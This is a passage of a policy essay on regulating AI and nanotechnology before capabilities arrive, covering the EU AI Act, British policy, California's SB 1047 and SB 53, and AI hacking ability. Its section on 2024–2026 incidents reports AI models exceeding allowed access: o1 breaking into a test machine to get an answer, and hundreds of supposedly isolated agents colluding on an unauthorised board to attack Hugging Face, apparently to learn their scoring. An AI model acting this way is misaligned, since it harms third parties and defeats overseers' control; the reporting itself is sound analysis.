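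- Builders of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The chapter almost entirely dropped the idea of intended purpose. Scharre and Lamberth's advice to leave technical details out of preventive rules does not work well for a product with no particular purpose, and the negotiators chose a technical threshold because they had few alternatives.

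### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked for

The companies also wanted regulation to depend on how a system is used. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper that *Time* magazine later obtained through a freedom of information request. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, while accepting that people could use it in high-risk ways. It objected to a proposal to treat a system as high-risk merely because its text or images could pass for human work. According to *Time*, Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use rather than those that build general-purpose systems.

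If only a declared purpose can make a system high-risk, a general-purpose model will never be high-risk, however capable it becomes. This resembles the old British definition of an autonomous weapon. The companies did not need to tell officials that their models were primitive, which would have contradicted what they were telling customers.

Their argument has some merit. OpenAI cannot foresee everything a customer will do, and an employer knows much more about its own hiring than a model builder does. But the employer can't retrain the model or inspect its training data. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, makes this point, saying that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

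The effect of the lobbying is hard to judge. The Slovenian exclusion was close to what the companies wanted, and Parliament did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default. But both Parliament and the final Act imposed separate duties on the developers of these models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the remark within days.

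### The British argument for waiting

The British government published its white paper on AI on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The paper set out five principles, including safety and fairness, which the government asked existing regulators to apply without any new statute. The government warned that rushing to legislate would burden businesses and make it harder to respond to new developments. It called specific regulation of foundation models "premature".

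This was only partly a claim about feasibility. The white paper described these models as potentially transformative and did not deny that they worked. It argued that people did not yet understand the technology well enough to write good rules, which is the first half of the Collingridge dilemma. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, made the same argument in October 2023, when he asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once understanding of the risks had matured, but it did not say how anyone would know when that had happened.

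Early evidence suggested that existing law could regulate some aspects of generative AI. Two days after the white paper appeared, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT under the EU's general privacy law, which Britain had kept in nearly the same form after leaving the Union. OpenAI restored the service in late April after giving users more information and more control over their data. Like the Illinois biometrics act, the privacy law covers data regardless of the technology used, but it gives no regulator the power to demand safety tests.

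In 2023 Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to test advanced models and give some warning of their risks. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's expertise. But the institute is not a regulator, and companies let it test their models voluntarily. The committee concluded that this arrangement guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

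### Whether Europe legislated too quickly

Advocates of restraint can point to how the EU wrote its rules. Foundation models were among the last of the twelve topics that the Council of the EU (2023) listed for political agreement in the final round. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) shows that negotiators were still revising the exemption for open-source models on the day the round began. The original draft had also gone out of date within 19 months, much as the British government had warned that early laws would.

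They can also point to the delays. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to simplify several digital laws. The part on AI moved the start of the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

The main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write detailed standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but those that do can presume they comply with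 the law.

Uncertainty about the delay made planning costly for firms. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) was still asking governments for flexibility on five unresolved topics. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June, about five weeks before the original deadline. A firm that had gambled on a postponement was better off than one that had spent money needlessly early to meet that deadline.

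Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the omnibus gave the EU more time but did not fix the law. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real".

These drawbacks are real, but they are weak evidence against the late additions. The delayed rules were the high-risk ones, whose basic design had been in the draft since April 2021 and which the institutions had debated for more than three years. The chapter on general-purpose models was the hurried part, yet its duties began to apply on schedule in August 2025 and became enforceable on schedule in August 2026. If haste were the main problem, that chapter should have been delayed instead of the high-risk rules.

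The chapter stayed on schedule partly because the negotiators left out much of the detail. Companies can show compliance through a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any formal standards for general-purpose models, so their builders lacked the legal presumption of compliance that such standards provide. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

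It's also too early to know whether the chapter works. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model builders, had found the office very cooperative until then.

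Enforcement by the member states is further behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point. The same article quotes Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another AI company's systems in July.

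### What Britain had enacted by late 2026

Britain had still not passed a general law on AI or imposed binding safety duties on the companies that build the most advanced models. The Labour Party promised such duties in its 2024 manifesto and won that year's election, but its government never introduced a bill to create them. Parliament passed narrower measures, such as the offences on sexual deepfakes. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights acknowledged that many existing laws may apply to AI, but called the overall picture "patchy and confused" and asked for dedicated legislation.

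The closest thing to an AI law was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would mainly require essential services and data centres to protect themselves and report attacks. In October the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen. Further regulations and a consultation would have to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

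By then the government no longer considered it too early to act. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (30 November 2026) describes AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". The institute had briefed Burnham on the growing risks, so the warning system had worked. Yet he told a parliamentary committee that international principles should come before a British bill, and that he hoped to agree on them at a summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that there was no timetable for a bill after the summit, although Burnham accepted that some safeguards might have to come sooner.

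A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the BBC a different reason for not legislating, which was that a British law might cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). This may well be a sound worry for a country that depends on American companies. But it would have been just as sound in 2023, and it will remain so however well people understand the technology. It may also become harder to overcome as British businesses rely more on these models.

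### Dating the models and the rules

The capability has two reasonable dates, because businesses used language models well before the public did. The lead times run from the Commission's April 2021 draft, which contained only a tacit assumption, and from the March 2023 white paper.

| Capability | First demonstration (*d*) | First documented use (*u*) | Lead time from 2021 | Lead time from 2023 |
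|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that companies build into many products | May 2020, with GPT-3 | June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers | None | None |
| The same kind of model, in direct use by the general public | May 2020, with GPT-3 | November 2022, with ChatGPT | 1 year 7 months | None |

The first binding European rule written for these models took effect in August 2025, about five years after business use began and two years and eight months after public use began, though privacy law covered part of the gap. Britain still has no such rule, six and a half years after business use began and four years after public use began.

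Even if the Commission had included general-purpose models in its first draft, the rules would almost certainly not have been ready for ChatGPT. The Act took more than three years to pass, twice as long as the time between that draft and ChatGPT's release. The early start still helped, because the European Parliament already had a bill to which it could add a chapter when ChatGPT appeared. The first duties on general-purpose models took effect a little over two years after Parliament's text of June 2023. If the British government had introduced a bill in March 2023 and moved at that speed, it could have had binding rules by the summer of 2025.

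## Dangerous capabilities of advanced AI, 2015 to 2026

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models that could cause large-scale harm, such as by helping someone attack a power grid. In 2015 the debate was about a more remote danger, that machines might outsmart people and turn against them. Many AI researchers thought this was too far off to be worth their time.

### Mars, Stanford and the White House

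Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of that view in February 2015. In an interview that Splinter reposted as *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He saw no realistic path from the software of the time to an evil machine, which he thought might be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

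Ng was explaining his choice of research and gave legislators no advice. He conceded a nearer problem, that machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields faster than industrialisation had. Fortune (2016) reported that when he repeated the comparison a year later, he said he did not object to others starting committees to study killer robots, but he did not want to be on one.

In September 2016, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Its panel of seventeen experts saw "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to in the near future. It warned that poorly informed regulation could stifle innovation or drive it elsewhere. But it conceded that people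 would be able to use AI to do harm, and it wanted governments to hire technical experts. Without them, it wrote in *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*, officials might "simply take the word of industry technologists".

The panel was confident partly because each AI application in 2016 took years of specialised research. It therefore expected new abilities to arrive gradually, although it allowed that a small improvement could occasionally have large effects. If each application had continued to need that much research, a government could have noticed a dangerous program while engineers were still developing it. Large language models undermined this assumption because a single model can write essays, translate and look for flaws in software.

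The White House came closest to arguing that regulation could wait because the most advanced AI was far off. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016) stated that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The council agreed with what it saw as the consensus among private-sector experts that AI as capable as a person at every mental task was at least decades away.

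But their main argument, which did not depend on that forecast, was that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on later ones. This argument is better than one based on a date because it still holds if the date is wrong. It fails only if the later danger calls for a rule that present dangers do not, such as a duty to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

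The officials also conceded that AI forecasts had a poor record, and they recommended that the government watch for milestones. One was a program that could apply what it had learned from one task to another, so that a system trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. Language models could do this sort of thing within a few years. But in their recommendations on monitoring, the officials did not explain what the government should do once somebody reached a milestone.

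In 2016, White House officials thought superintelligence was distant, but they expected AI to play a growing role in cyberattacks.

### What SB 1047 required

After ChatGPT appeared, governments began discussing superintelligence. In September 2023, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warned against basing policy on "speculative and technically disputed" claims that it was imminent. It wanted leaders to focus on AI's more gradual problems.

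In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill that did not depend on superintelligence. It applied to models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered a modified version if another company had spent at least $10 million on the changes.

In its final form, the bill would have required a developer to:

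- write and publish a safety plan, and follow it
- take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm
- be able to shut down the models it controlled
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

SB 1047 defined severe harm quite narrowly. The definition included weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm from a model acting with little human supervision. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly came down to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

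### Which opponents called the harms hypothetical

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the most direct argument that the technology was not yet feasible. In May 2024 he wrote on X that researchers needed at least a hint of how to build a machine smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control machines much smarter than people. He compared such concern to worrying in 1925 about the safety of transatlantic jets. He also said the case for SB 1047 rested on an illusion of existential risk.

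The aviation comparison is a weaker argument for deferral than it looks. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when nobody knew how to build a jet airliner. The act introduced pilot licences and inspections of existing aircraft, which later regulators could build on.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, made a milder version of the claim. She objected that the bill focused too heavily on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation and discrimination. This is partly an argument about priorities, and a legislature can address both kinds of risk.

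Most of the other prominent opponents had different reasons:

- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models and would damage open-source software and academic research. She also objected that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes.
- Ng no longer relied on Mars. He argued that governments should regulate applications and not the underlying technology, since an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb.
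- Meta feared that the liability would discourage companies from releasing models openly.
- OpenAI thought the federal government should regulate the most advanced models because they affect national security.

None of these objections becomes weaker as models become more capable, and OpenAI's, if anything, becomes stronger. The industry was also divided. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

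### The veto message

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he came close to a feasibility claim in one phrase, calling AI "a technology still in its infancy". But he also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve.

He gave three main reasons. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous or more so. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, and a fixed number of calculations also becomes outdated quickly, since better methods let companies train an equally capable model with fewer. But his objection supports a wider law or a better threshold, and in making it he assumed that dangerous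 models might well appear.

Newsom's second reason was that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. OpenAI had made a similar argument to European officials about GPT-3. The argument makes more sense for screening job applicants than for hacking, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous even if its owner sells it as a writing assistant.

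Lastly, Newsom wanted any rule to follow from "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Casper and colleagues criticise a similar demand for strong evidence. Newsom's condition could postpone a law indefinitely if nobody decides how much evidence is enough. He did not set a standard, but he arranged for somebody to collect the evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he enlisted leading experts, including Li, to help the state.

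In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener replied that the governor was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point, although a badly targeted bill can go too far in some respects and not far enough in others. The veto deferred regulation, but its stated grounds were mostly about drafting, so it does not count as a case of a politician saying that the technology did not exist.

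### SB 53

The experts reported in June 2025. They thought governments could prepare for a harm without first seeing it happen, and they warned that the opportunity to set up good rules might not last. Wiener turned many of their recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their safety tests when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down, and it imposes no general duty of reasonable care.

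SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations that Newsom had criticised, and its rules still did not depend on where companies used their models, so two of his three objections to SB 1047 applied to it as well. But SB 53 required much less of companies, which was probably the more important difference. In September 2026, Newsom went further and signed an executive order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

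### What experts said about hacking in 2023 and 2024

Hacking is a good capability to score because you can usually check whether a program got into a computer, and because SB 1047 named it.

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had significant limitations as a hacking tool and was no improvement on existing software for the main steps of an attack. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, but that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. This forecast turned out to be very accurate. Neither organisation offered its assessment as a reason to delay a law, and both carefully limited their claims to a particular moment or a short period.

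In February 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that software built on GPT-4 had broken into 11 of 15 test websites without human help. In April they tested it on 15 published flaws, most of them in real software. It could exploit 13 of them when given the public description of the flaw, but only one without it. So the model could already exploit flaws that people had described to it, but was still poor at finding them itself.

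That September, about two weeks before the veto, OpenAI released its o1 model and rated its cybersecurity risk as low. One of the tests behind the rating was faulty, and the model could not complete it as intended. Instead, the model gained access to the machine running the tests and got the answer from there. OpenAI considered this harmless but noted that the model had reached its goal by acquiring access that nobody had meant it to have. OpenAI had therefore published some evidence of an empirical trajectory before Newsom signed his veto message.

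In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty targets and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. Outside experts complained that the company had published few details they could check, and Anthropic said that Claude had sometimes invented results.

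### The incidents of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software.

Calling a product too dangerous to sell also promotes it, so an outside review was useful. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice. A seven-month difference matters a lot to a security team that has to repair its systems but little to a legislature, which would have needed to start years earlier in either case.

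The capability did not stay restricted for long. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

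Other companies had similar accidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed incidents.

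As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given, in ways their developers had not wanted. None of these models resembled the evil machine that Ng had put hundreds of years away, so he could still be right about evil machines. But his prediction was little help in judging whether AI would soon do something dangerous without permission.

The incidents are also relevant to Newsom's second objection. Hugging Face was attacked during a test, before any customer had used those agents in a high-risk setting, so a law that covered only how companies deploy AI would not have applied. SB 1047 would have required a safety plan before training began.

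On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The 2024 o1 test seems relevant, since OpenAI had published an example of a model going beyond the limits of a test. But one small case does not show that the company should have expected hundreds of agents to attack another firm.

### Alarms that came too early

Sceptics can point to warnings that proved premature. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. GPT-2 often became incoherent within a few paragraphs. OpenAI released the whole model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A legislature that had acted on the first announcement would have written a law about fake news, which later did much less damage to elections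 than people had feared.

Warnings that AI could help people make biological weapons also went beyond the evidence at first. In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published an experiment in which teams planned imaginary biological attacks. Teams with access to a language model produced plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. But by the middle of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The sceptics were right about the models of early 2024, but RAND's result was out of date within about eighteen months.

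These examples are a good reason to test a company's warnings before acting on them, but a weaker reason to ignore the next warning. GPT-2 and Mythos were both described by the companies that made them as too dangerous to release, and legislators could learn which warning to believe only from independent testing.

The more careful sceptics have changed their argument since 2016. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones.

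Hacking seems to be on the fast side of that divide, since an attack either succeeds or fails. They propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which for hacking would presumably include repairing vulnerable software sooner. This is a case against some kinds of regulation, but not a reason for a government to wait.

### Scoring the claim about hacking

The lead times in the table start in August 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047 and opponents were calling the harms it targeted hypothetical. "Rules" here means rules that put duties on developers, since hacking itself was already a crime.

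| Event | First demonstration (*d*) | First documented use or harm (*u*) | First binding rule (*r*) | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use a general-purpose model to do much of the work of breaking into organisations | February 2024, on test websites | Summer 2025, against at least 17 organisations | August 2025 in the EU; January 2026 in California | About 1 year |
| AI agents break into another company's systems without being told to | September 2024, on a small scale, in an OpenAI test | July 2026, at Hugging Face | The same | Nearly 2 years |
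| An AI-assisted cyberattack kills many people or does $500 million of damage | None | None known | The same | Still running |

The opponents can fairly say that the bill addressed the harm in the last row, which is still hypothetical. But the capability that could lead to that harm already worked in laboratories when they spoke, and criminals were using it a year later.

The time without rules was short. In the first row it was at most a few weeks in Europe and about five months in California, and in the second row the rules came first. These results are much better than those for autonomous weapons or sexual deepfakes. Europe achieved this because it had started on its law in 2021, and California because Wiener decided to try again.

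The rules were fairly weak when the agents attacked Hugging Face, though. The EU could not yet fine anybody for breaking its rules on these models. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, and the break-in probably fell far below those thresholds. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, most of its duties would have been in force for eighteen months by then. An outside auditor might have noticed that the agents were not properly isolated, but there's no way to know.

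### The argument about superintelligence now

The debate of 2015 has returned in a different form. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules for it. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

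Opponents still call the danger hypothetical, but they no longer base their case on superintelligence being centuries away. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the claims companies make for language models, objects mainly on other grounds. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) argues that a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also complains that the bill concentrates on "hypothetical future risks" at the expense of current ones, but he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and that the country certainly needs an AI agency.

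Marcus prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. It would let developers build more capable general systems only after showing an independent authority that they could control those systems. The rule would not require predicting when superintelligence will arrive, but someone would have to judge the evidence of control.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would ban existing AI because of what later AI might do, which is nearly the opposite of arguing that the technology is not yet feasible. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to it, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Sanders and Casar have themselves said that today's models can automate such research and hack into computers,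 so by their own account the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell.

This is a serious drafting problem, like the one delegates in Geneva had with naval guns. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then repeats the process. But to explain how the ban would work, he pointed to the original bill, which Reason notes never defines recursive self-improvement.

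Evidence about AI self-improvement is starting to appear. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. This is far from showing that self-improvement will run away, but it gives legislators something to measure.

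President Trump has resisted tighter oversight, and Cappelletti calls competition with China a central argument against sweeping restrictions. Sanders replies that the United States and China could negotiate, as Reagan and Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

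It is too early to judge these predictions. White House officials in 2016 considered human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years, a period that ends in 2036. The result will also depend on the definition used. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, a system is superintelligent if it can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas many researchers reserve the word for a system that far exceeds human performance. A system could meet the bill's definition, and people could start arguing about whether it does, well before anyone builds the kind of machine that Ng was asked about.

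## Nanotechnology and driverless cars, where the capability came late

Apart from superintelligence, most of the technologies described so far arrived within about a decade of someone calling them distant, but people remember such cases better than the ones where nothing happened. In 2004, by contrast, scientific advisers in Britain said that a much-feared kind of nanotechnology was too far off for regulators to worry about, and nobody has built it since. Companies developing driverless cars claimed instead that their technology was nearly ready, and most of the companies were wrong by years.

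### Drexler's assemblers and Joy's warning

In 1986 K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines he called assemblers. An assembler would be far too small to see, and would build a product piece by piece by holding reactive molecules in the right position to bond. Since an assembler would itself be made of molecules, it could also build another assembler. If each new assembler did the same, there would be about a trillion after 40 doublings.

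Factories that copy themselves were an attractive idea because they would keep doubling in number and soon be very cheap. But Drexler warned that the same doubling might let replicators tough enough to live outdoors outcompete plants and bacteria and destroy the biosphere within days, a scenario people came to call "grey goo".

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the warning to a much larger audience in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Physicists had convinced him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon, but in 1999 a physicist he knew told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy changed his mind and wrote that the breakthrough leading to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. He thought that building replicators would require only knowledge, not the rare materials and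 large facilities that nuclear weapons had required. He therefore wanted people to give up some lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

Joy based his forecast on progress in a related field. A switch made from one molecule might be a useful part for a tiny machine, but researchers could make one without knowing how to build a machine that makes such switches, let alone one that copies itself.

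### Why chemists doubted that assemblers could work

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley argued that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each atom it was adding and each of the atoms around it. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, there would not be room for enough of them. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and the finger could not release it.

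Drexler and Smalley debated this in print in December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces their four letters. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley objected to. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are held in place by bonds to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

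Smalley responded that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water and could not make anything unstable in water. That would rule out silicon, steel and most of the other materials of modern technology. If they worked without water, they would depend on a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to explain it.

Drexler answered that his system would resemble a factory, with conveyors bringing molecules together in a fixed position instead of letting them collide in a liquid. This would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules involved from meeting. For suitable molecules, he expected millions of steps a second with the reliability of a computer's switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the position or the molecules, or choose to make something else.

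Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to move relative to one another in a particular way, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He suspected that the list of reactions that would work reliably was "very, very short".

Both men had interests beyond the chemistry. Smalley had campaigned for federal nanotechnology research and feared that talk of grey goo would turn the public against it. Drexler ran the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. He thought false assurances of impossibility would eventually provoke a worse backlash, and he called for an independent scientific review.

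Congress had already provided for something like it, in a law that President Bush signed two days after the letters appeared. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that self-assembling molecules could certainly be used to make materials and simple devices. But each added part can introduce an error, so without error correction, the share of products that work falls almost to zero as they become more complicated. Systems like Drexler's would also have to be extremely fast and waste almost no energy. The committee acknowledged that people had made technical arguments that this was achievable. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found the reliability of such systems very hard to predict and wanted experiments.

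The committee thus stopped well short of Smalley's view that assemblers were impossible. The difference affects scoring, because a single working assembler would refute Smalley's view, but a claim that assemblers are far off can be correct even if one is eventually built.

### How the academies separated grey goo from nanoparticles

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Newspapers were full of stories about grey goo, and the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, had called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The two bodies published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, on 29 July 2004.

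The academies found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and they advised regulators to concentrate on more pressing matters. At the time, nobody could build a machine of any size that gathered its own raw materials and copied itself, and a microscopic one would also have required chemistry that nobody had demonstrated.

They were much more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, which are usually less than 100 millionths of a millimetre across. Companies were already putting titanium dioxide nanoparticles in sunscreen. A gram of very small particles has far more surface area than a gram of coarse powder, so it can react differently, and small particles can reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. But the law generally treated the two as the same substance, so a company that had tested the powder did not have to test the nanoparticles.

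The academies made several specific requests:

- Regulators should treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new substance.
- An independent scientific committee should assess nanoparticles before companies put them in consumer products, and the list of ingredients should mention them.
- Factories and laboratories should handle nanoparticles as if they were hazardous until research showed otherwise.
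- Nobody should deliberately release free nanoparticles into the environment, for instance to clean up polluted soil, until more was known.

The academies did not wait for proof that manufactured nanoparticles were harmful. There was little evidence at the time that the particles had hurt anyone, but the academies had a definite product, a plausible way for it to do harm, and an identifiable gap in the law, none of which they had for grey goo.

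Drexler himself had become less worried about accidents by then. Seven weeks earlier he and Chris Phoenix had published a paper on the subject, which the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) announced. They argued that a molecular factory need not be able to move around, feed itself or evolve, so nobody had to build a free-living replicator to get the benefits. Such a replicator would be difficult to make, and people would have little reason to want one. They thought governments could and should prohibit building one, but considered new weapons a more serious problem.

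A ban that narrow would have done almost no harm. Joy's broader proposal could have done a lot of harm, because "nanotechnology" also covers much ordinary research in chemistry and medicine. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, for example, use nanoparticles made of fat to carry the mRNA into cells.

### What has happened since 2004

Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler, so the academies' claim has held for more than 22 years. Joy's 20 years ended in 2020.

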